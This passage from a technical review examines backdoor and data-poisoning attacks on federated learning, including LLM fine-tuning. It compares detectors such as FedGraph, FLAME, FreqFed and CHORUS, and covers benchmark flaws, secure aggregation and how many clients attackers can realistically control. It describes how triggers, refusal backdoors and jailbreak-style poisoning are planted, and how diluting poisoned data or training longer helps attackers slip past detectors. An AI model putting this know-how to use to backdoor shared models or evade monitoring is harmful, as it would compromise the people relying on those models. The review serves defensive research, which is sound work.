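FedGraph's results on other tasks are harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, the ASR is consistently below 10%, but it was 29% to 50% with FedGraph when the attack made the model misjudge the sentiment of a sentence. The rate was about the same without the trigger, so most of these misjudgments were probably ordinary errors. In the jailbreak task, where the attacker wants the model to answer dangerous requests, undefended models complied with 28% to 57% of requests with the trigger and 28% to 64% without it. The poisoned data had weakened the models' refusals in general, so the attack had hardly created a backdoor.

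### Changing the share of poisoned data

Chen and colleagues also varied the poisoned data rate ρ on malicious clients. The figures below are averages of their results for the five attacks.

| Poisoned data rate ρ | ASR, no defence | True positive rate, FedGraph | ASR, FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28.3% | 86.5% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 53.1% | 85.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 59.1% | 92.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 94.0% | 0% |

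(The text gives the first ASR as 38.33%, which doesn't match the individual results.)

Increasing the share of poisoned data, ρ, makes the attack stronger and somewhat easier to detect, which fits the trade-off between stealth and strength. But cutting ρ from 80% to 20% lowers the true positive rate by only 7.5 percentage points.

The single-step formula suggests that diluted attackers whose clean gradients are at right angles can stay this similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, only if the poisoned gradient is at least $2(1-\rho)/\rho$ times as long as the clean one. The required ratio is 2 at ρ = 50%, 8 at 20% and 18 at 10%. A large ratio is plausible because a chat model already handles ordinary requests well, so its error is small on clean examples and large on examples that answer a request with an insult. The clean gradients may also be far from right angles, as the round with closely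 matching honest clients suggests. In either case, clean data would hide an attacker less well than in the earlier examples with gradients of equal length.

The lowest rate tested was 20%, so the sweep doesn't cover the lower rates where dilution should matter most. At 20%, the attack with the word "BadMagic" still reached an ASR of 57% without a defence. With FedGraph, which caught 80% of those malicious updates, the ASR stayed at zero, but training lasted at most 20 rounds. The updates it missed could have a larger effect in longer training, through backdoor leakage.

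### Fewer attackers

Like other similarity rules, FedGraph works less well against a lone attacker. If the honest clients aren't similar enough to have edges either, all ten triples are (0, 0, 0) and the server can't distinguish the clients. With one attacker, the average true positive rate fell to 32% and the false positive rate rose to 12%. Chen and colleagues point out that such an attack is also weak, with an average ASR of 10% under plain averaging.

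One result with three attackers doesn't fit this trade-off. FedGraph caught only 17% of malicious updates from Sleeper, compared with 73% to 80% for the other four attacks. Sleeper's ASR was 34.0% with FedGraph and 30.9% without a defence. Each detection rate is based on at most 60 decisions, and the tables don't show variation between repeated runs, so the Sleeper result could be due to chance or a real weakness.

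### Doubts about the experiment

Chen and colleagues' measurements of ordinary performance look wrong. They report perplexities of 255,749 for plain averaging, 101,118 for FLAME, 458,927 for FreqFed and 353 for FedGraph. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that gave equal probability to all 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in LLaMA-2's vocabulary would score 32,000. Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets that Chen and colleagues used, with an attacker present and no defense, and their average loss of 1.236 corresponds to a perplexity of 3.4.

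Different test texts can hardly explain such a large gap, so either the training damaged the models or the calculation is wrong. In the negative-sentiment task, the undefended LLaMA model produced insults on at most 3% of prompts without a trigger, so it had not simply learned to give the attacker's answer to every prompt. But training may have been close to breaking down, because the shared model repeated "2024" over and over when malicious clients multiplied their updates by 2 instead of 1.2. It is therefore unclear how well the comparison would apply to models that work properly.

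In the non-IID tests, FedGraph's true positive rate was 98.3% at both α = 10 and α = 100, but 85.3% at α = 0.1. On IID data, it was 91.8%. If the method worked mainly because honest clients differ, α = 0.1 should have been its best case. As with FoolsGold, differences in the attackers' own clean data may explain why it wasn't. For Sleeper at α = 0.1, FedGraph caught 56% of malicious updates and flagged 15% of honest ones.

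These tests varied the length of the clients' texts, in five classes, but not their subjects, so they are weak evidence about clients such as a bank and a hospital that fine-tune a model together. The paper states that greater differences between clients strengthen the attacks, but in its table, where a lower α means greater differences, the attack success rate without a defense is lowest at α = 0.1 (55.9%) and highest at α = 100 (72.9%).

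### Conflicting results for FreqFed

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, found that FreqFed worked well in a similar setting. Ten clients fine-tuned 7-billion-weight models on IID question-answering data for 100 rounds. The clients were all honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, which made up 10% of their data. Without a defence, the ASR exceeded 60% when 40% of the clients were affected. FreqFed and Krum kept it near zero as long as fewer than half were affected.

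Basic Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. If affected and clean updates had been indistinguishable, it would have picked an affected client in about 40% of rounds, and the backdoor should have entered the model. Krum's result therefore shows that a diluted backdoor left a usable signal at ρ = 10%, half the lowest rate in the FedGraph sweep.

The clients' data may explain the contradiction. On IID data, honest clients tend to form the tight majority that FreqFed relies on. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, honest clients had less similar data, and attackers who poisoned half their data could form the tighter group. The two studies also used different adapter sizes, learning rates and tasks, so the difference in data is only the most likely cause. Zhao and colleagues report the ASR but not the share of affected clients that each defence removed.

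They also measured how the backdoor's signal changes during training. They modeled an affected client's update with a version of the mixture formula. They estimated the backdoor's direction as the difference between the mean affected update and the mean clean one, then compared the length of the global update's component in that direction with the length of the remainder. The signal rose quickly, peaked and then faded slowly. This supports the earlier argument that malicious updates start to look like honest ones once the shared model has learned the backdoor. A server couldn't make this measurement, because it wouldn't know which clients are affected.

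### When every client carries some poison

Clean data hide a backdoor best when every client has the same share of poisoned data, because the attack then adds no variance between clients. Zhao and colleagues found that when every client's data contained poison, a poisoning rate of 2% was enough for an attack success rate above 70%.

*ProtegoFed* tested existing defences with 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data. FreqFed left the attack success rate above 90% in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. There were no clean clients for FreqFed to select, so this result doesn't show how well it works against a malicious minority.

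The signal still exists before each client averages its gradients. In the paper's method, clients compute a separate gradient for every training example, group the examples by their gradients and discard the suspicious ones. The server helps by combining the centres of the clients' main groups. In the main tests, this method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. It protects honest clients from bad data but doesn't help a server identify attackers, because a malicious client could skip the procedure.

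The signal was also much clearer in one half of the adapter, $B$, than in the other, $A$. On one dataset, the method found every poisoned example using gradients for $B$ in the last layer, but only 37% using gradients for $A$. The paper attributes this to the random starting values of $A$. Another reason may be that the gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, which is zero before training.

### Testing adapters by their behaviour

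Biswas and colleagues studied a lone attacker in a network without a server. Each of 16 participants exchanged adapters with three neighbours and averaged them with its own. The participants had very different mixes of tasks (α = 0.1). The attacker poisoned 15% of its data in the Alpaca experiments and 30% in those on Dolly-15k, another instruction dataset, so that its model would refuse any request containing the trigger. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests on average, even though they had no poisoned data. On LLaMA with Alpaca, the refusal rate stayed at its normal level for about ten rounds before it climbed, so the attack would not have shown up in a shorter experiment.

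They adapted AlignIns, the detector that compares the directions and signs of updates, to groups of three received adapters. It caught 75% to 97% of the malicious adapters but also rejected 34% to 37% of the honest ones. In almost every round, the adapted detector rejects the adapter furthest from the median, so a participant with three honest neighbours usually rejects one of them.

The lowest and highest of these true positive rates both came from attackers with 15% poisoned data, so the results don't suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean data reliably hid the attackers. However, the attackers in these tests ignored every adapter they received, so their own adapters could drift further from the others each round. This could make them easier to detect than attackers who start each round from a shared model.

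The paper's proposed defence, CHORUS, tests how each adapter behaves. The receiver writes a prompt with an example of a refusal and counts how often the adapter copies it, since a model with a refusal backdoor copies such examples more readily. CHORUS also looks for a memorised refusal. Showing a sentence in the prompt normally makes a model much more likely to produce it, but makes little difference if the model has already memorised it. All receivers of the same adapter share their results. CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in the main tests, rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones and kept the ASR at or below 2.2%. It made each run three to four times as long. It also looks specifically for refusals, so other backdoors would need different tests.

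It may be possible to detect a backdoor in a finished adapter without running any prompts. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 statistics of its weight matrices and trained a simple classifier to recognise poisoned ones. It made no errors on unseen adapters from three families of models. But training it required adapters already labelled as clean or poisoned, which a federated server doesn't normally have. The classifier also examined the accumulated result of fine-tuning, whereas the server has to judge each client's change in a single round.

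## Independent comparisons and evidence from deployed systems

Papers that introduce a detector usually report that it outperforms other detectors. When other researchers ran many defences under one protocol, they found much weaker detection and no defence that was consistently best. Their results also conflict with each other, probably because the comparisons differ in how long the attackers train and how often they take part.

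### Six detectors under one protocol

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors against the same attacks. In each round, the server randomly selected 10 of 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and 30 of 3,550 on FEMNIST. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients (ε = 10%) and put the trigger in 20 of every 64 samples (ρ = 31%). The attack began after the shared model had converged and lasted 300 rounds on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for a fixed patch trigger, counting only rounds with at least one malicious client. The attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

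| Defence | Precision, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Precision, FEMNIST | True positive rate, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.2% | – | – |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 13.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.1% | 93.7% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 18.1% | 23.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% | 29.5% | 42.7% |
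| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% | 10.6% | 21.4% |

Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. The CIFAR-10 rounds with an attacker contained 1.5 malicious clients on average, so flagging clients at random would give a baseline precision of about 15%. On FEMNIST, the baseline would be about 10%.

FLAME did far worse than chance at identifying malicious clients on CIFAR-10. Judging by its two rates, it dropped about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, which would raise the malicious clients' share of the average from 15% to about 23%. FLAME failed in the same way in Li and Dai's tests, and in both cases the backdoor worked better with FLAME than without it.

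BackdoorIndicator, Li and Dai's own detector, plants an extra task in the shared model and uses it to test the models that clients return. It had a true positive rate of 67% on CIFAR-10, but its low precision implies that it flagged about nine clients in ten. In rounds without an attacker, it flagged 99.1% of honest clients.

RFLBAT, the detector based on principal components, lowered the ASR by about a third. In this comparison it caught fewer than a quarter of the attackers on FEMNIST, whereas in its original evaluation it kept the ASR at about 1% on that dataset with half the clients malicious. The original evaluation poisoned half of every malicious batch and put many attackers in every round. When ten of 100 clients are drawn at random and ε = 10%, about 41% of malicious updates arrive in a round with no other malicious update. A rule that treats the more uniform cluster as suspect has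 little evidence to use in such rounds.

Multi-Krum performed best on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. Even with that information, it found only 26% of them on FEMNIST. DeepSight, which clusters returned models by signs of what data they were trained on, performed best on FEMNIST but caught almost no malicious clients on CIFAR-10. FLDetector compares each client's update with a prediction from that client's history. On CIFAR-10, its precision and true positive rate were identical for all five attacks, so the type of attack seems not to have affected which clients it flagged.

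The comparison also covers rules that reweight or combine updates without flagging any clients. FoolsGold raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 86.5%. With no attack, a FEMNIST model trained from scratch reached 10.2% accuracy under FoolsGold and 74.8% under plain averaging. Krum held the patch trigger's ASR to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, but edge-case images still had an ASR of 96.5% on FEMNIST, slightly above the 91.6% without a defense.

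Two attacks, A3FL and IBA, optimise the trigger itself against the current shared model. IBA reached 100% on CIFAR-10 under all six detectors. Dao and colleagues write that precision and recall fell to near-random or ineffective levels against these attacks, but in their own table Multi-Krum still caught 82% of IBA's malicious updates. The better explanation is another of their observations: IBA's trigger fooled the model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had sent a poisoned update. A filter on updates can't remove a weakness that honest training leaves in the model. (Doan and Wong, two of the authors of *BackFed*, also co-wrote the IBA paper.)

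### Why the results for FLAME conflict

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, obtained much better results with FLAME. They tested it against the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. The attacker controlled four of 100 clients, the server drew ten clients at random per round, and the attack lasted 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, only 5 of every 64 of the malicious clients' training samples carried the trigger (ρ = 8%).

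FLAME reports an attack success rate of 3.2% for a split trigger on CIFAR-10 with its defence in place. Testing the same defence, Lian and colleagues measured 8.8%, and Dao and colleagues measured 49.6%, higher than the 37.8% they found without a defence.

The next table shows how Lian and colleagues' four defences handled attackers on CIFAR-10 who all used the complete trigger.

| Defence | Malicious updates admitted | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
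|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 9.4% | 84.5% |
| FLAME | 21.8% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| FLTrust | 63.5% | 20.6% | 86.5% |
| Clipping and noise | 100% | 71.5% | 86.6% |

FLTrust requires clean data on the server. The server trains on this data and weights each client's update by how well it agrees with the server's own, so a malicious update that FLTrust admits may still have little effect. This explains how FLTrust could admit three times as many malicious updates as FLAME and end with a lower ASR.

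FLAME was detecting malicious updates here, since a rule that dropped 40% of clients at random would have admitted 60% of those updates. By the mixture formula, detection should have been harder than in the *BackFed* tests, because each malicious client adds one-sixteenth as much variance when ρ falls from 31% to 8%, and the attacker also had fewer clients.

Longer training is the most likely reason for the difference. Lian and colleagues had attackers make two, four or six passes over their data, choosing the smallest number that gave the complete trigger an ASR of 90%. On CIFAR-10, even six passes didn't reach 90%, so attackers made six while honest clients made two. More passes produce a longer update, and Li and Dai's tests of the attacker's learning rate showed that FLAME is sensitive to an update's length. If this explanation is right, attackers who dilute their poison can lose much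 of the benefit by training longer to compensate.

The two studies agree more closely on handwriting, where Lian and colleagues' attackers used ρ = 31% and trained no longer than honest clients. FLAME stopped 80% of malicious updates on MNIST and 69% in the *BackFed* tests on FEMNIST. But its precision on FEMNIST was 13.5%, so much of the 69% came from flagging about half of all clients.

### How the design of a test changes its result

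Neither comparison varies ρ while holding everything else fixed. Dao and colleagues call 31% a low poisoning rate in explaining why the median and the trimmed mean fail. Their results are good evidence that detectors can fail at a fairly high ρ, but they can't show how much further detection falls at 5% or 1%.

Many experiments also include every malicious client in every round, as in the repeated image attacks in the paper that introduced distributed backdoors. With four malicious clients among 100 and ten clients drawn at random each round, all four would be selected together about once in 18,700 rounds. At least two would be selected in one round in 20, and three quarters of malicious updates would be the only malicious update in their round. Including all the malicious clients every time helps the attacker, because the pieces of the trigger reinforce each other, but it also helps any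 detector that looks for matching updates.

Dao and colleagues contradict the original paper on this attack, finding that splitting the trigger weakened the attack under random sampling. The split trigger's attack success rate was 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for a complete trigger with the same number of pixels. When they restored the original paper's rule for client participation, the split attack became stronger and lasted longer.

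The original comparison was also flawed because it set four attackers with one piece of the trigger each against a single attacker with the whole trigger, which changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues separated the two effects in 875 training runs. Going from one attacker to several, all using the complete trigger, raised the ASR in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. When the split and complete triggers were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, depending largely on where the pieces were placed. In a version of the original setting, one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the ASR achieved by four attackers who attacked once each.

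The same confusion can appear in defence papers that include this attack. Lian and colleagues examined 15 such papers. Four don't report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight don't state whether those clients took part in every round. All 15 tested only the complete trigger. But in models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece achieved a median of 86% of the whole trigger's attack success rate, so the rate for the whole trigger doesn't fully describe what the attacker has planted.

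Tuning can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On two small networks, the split trigger initially trailed the complete trigger by up to 56 points, but Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of training passes to suit the complete trigger. Once they tuned both attacks equally, the split trigger was slightly ahead. Tuning can also bias tests of detectors. If researchers choose a threshold using the attack they later test, the true positive rate measures how well the threshold fits that one attack. Dao and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original settings, which avoids this bias but may be unfair to a detector designed around other data.

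Programming errors can also distort comparisons. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and that the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. In the code for another attack, 3DFed, a mistake in the distance calculation had severely weakened the DeepSight defence. Lian and colleagues had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 defence runs because their first program passed some of the network's internal statistics through the defences.

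These problems are common in research on backdoor defences generally. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers, most of them about defences applied after training. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs. Tests against attackers who know the defence were rare, as were tests of attacks that leave the training labels correct. Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments with five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the setup, and some did much worse than published. The review isn't specific to federated learning, so it supports caution about federated detectors only by analogy.

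Which clients take part in each round also matters for benchmarks. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, with every client participating in every round. That setup is closer to a few hospitals training together than to millions of phones.

### Secure aggregation

A detector needs access to each client's update, but an update can reveal private data. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022), a thesis on privacy attacks, cites work that reconstructed training examples from gradients. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. For example, suppose two clients have updates of +0.04 and −0.02 for one weight and secretly agree on the random number 7.31. One adds it and sends 7.35, and the other subtracts it and sends −7.33. The server learns nothing useful from either message alone, but the two add up to 0.02,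 the correct sum of the updates. Real protocols do this for every weight and with many clients.

The server can't use that sum to compute the cosine similarity between two clients' updates or to find the updates' principal components. FLAME, FoolsGold, RFLBAT and the other detectors that examine individual updates therefore can't run as described. The server also can't clip long updates, because it can't measure the length of each one.

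One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and compare the groups, but this weakens both privacy and detection. If one of $k$ clients in a group is malicious, its deviation shrinks by a factor of $k$ in the group's average, while the ordinary spread between groups shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The gap in honest standard deviations therefore falls from $s$ to $s/\sqrt{k}$. In the earlier example with $S = 10$, a client with ρ = 50% had a gap of 5. In a group of ten the gap is 1.6, the same as for a client with ρ = 16% whom the server inspects alone. Each time the server rejects such a group, it also discards the updates of nine honest clients.

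A server can instead examine the combined model. Lian and colleagues note that such defences are less vulnerable to attackers who disguise individual updates, but they lower accuracy or need trusted resources such as clean data. They tested Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model give every input the same label, then trains the model to ignore that pattern. With 100 clean images, it reduced the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to between 12% and 58%, but also lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points.

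A detector could also read the updates inside a secure hardware enclave that hides them from the server's operator. CrowdGuard already uses enclaves on clients' devices, but this approach requires all participants to trust the hardware and accept the extra computation.

The client's software could also clip its update before masking it. This should work against an attacker who only poisons data, because the unmodified software still does the training and the clipping. An attacker who controls the software can skip the clipping.

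Gilbert proposes replacing secure aggregation with noise, partly because a dishonest server could invent fake clients and use them to unmask the real ones. Each client adds random noise to its update, and most of it averages out. With 100 clients, each can add noise ten times as large as the noise the final model must tolerate. The server would again see individual updates, but the noise that hides a client's data would also obscure the small differences a detector needs.

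### How many clients an attacker can control

Most experiments assume that an attacker controls between a few per cent and half of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is unrealistic for systems that train on phones. They put the practical limit for the share of compromised clients, ε, at about 0.1% for an attacker who only poisons data and 0.01% for one who tampers with the updates. Earlier work on attacks that reduce accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%.

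The paper's argument is mainly about cost. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each. The attacker would also have to break into the phones' software, evade malware checks and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker could reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably control the server as well.

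The limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, and no one measured them in deployed systems. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs a federated learning system. That gave them unusual knowledge of deployment but also a stake in the conclusion.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that lower overall accuracy, so their results don't carry over directly to backdoors. With plain averaging and 0.1% of clients controlled by attackers, data poisoning lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 85.1%. Honest clients' updates constantly correct such damage, but they usually don't remove a backdoor. In the word-prediction experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers who scaled their updates needed 0.01% of the participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor. Attackers who only poisoned data needed 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit proposed for this kind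 of attack.

A small ε also makes detection harder. At ε = 0.1% with 50 clients per round, about one round in 20 contains an attacker, who is almost always alone, so a similarity rule has no malicious pair to find. Larger rounds don't help PCA. In the earlier example with perpendicular gradients of equal length, even undiluted poison adds a variance of only 0.002, a tenth of the honest variance of 0.02. As ε falls, FLAME would still drop about the same large share of honest clients in every round, even though fewer rounds contain an attacker.

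Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a simple limit on the length of updates is enough in practice. In 5,000 rounds of slow poisoning at ε = 0.1%, accuracy under that rule fell by less than 5%. The long experiments on backdoor leakage went no lower than ε = 3%, so they don't show whether a backdoor would leak in at 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that comparing every pair of clients takes too much computation when a round has up to 5,000 clients, or about 12.5 million pairs.

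Their limits don't fit a group of hospitals or banks, because one malicious member out of ten already makes ε 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider tampering there unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Fraudulent customers or patients could still supply poisoned records to several honest members, in which case an update detector would have no malicious client to find.

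Later researchers have continued to use larger shares of malicious clients, with 10% in *BackFed* and 4% in the main tests by Lian and colleagues. Lian and colleagues name compromised device fleets, fake accounts and colluding organisations as realistic attackers. The argument that controlling so many clients would cost too much is weakest for fake accounts, because an attacker doesn't need to buy a phone for each one. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep such accounts out.

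### Evidence from production

All the attacks in these comparisons are simulations on public datasets. They show what an attacker with given resources could do, but not how often anyone tries. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that deployed applications, such as Gboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank, used only plain averaging to combine client updates. Production systems therefore provided little evidence about detectors at the time.

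A successful backdoor in a deployed system would be hard to document. The model would pass ordinary accuracy tests, so someone would have to come across the trigger by chance or know what to look for. If the operator used secure aggregation, they would have no individual updates to examine, so they might never identify the clients that planted even a confirmed backdoor.
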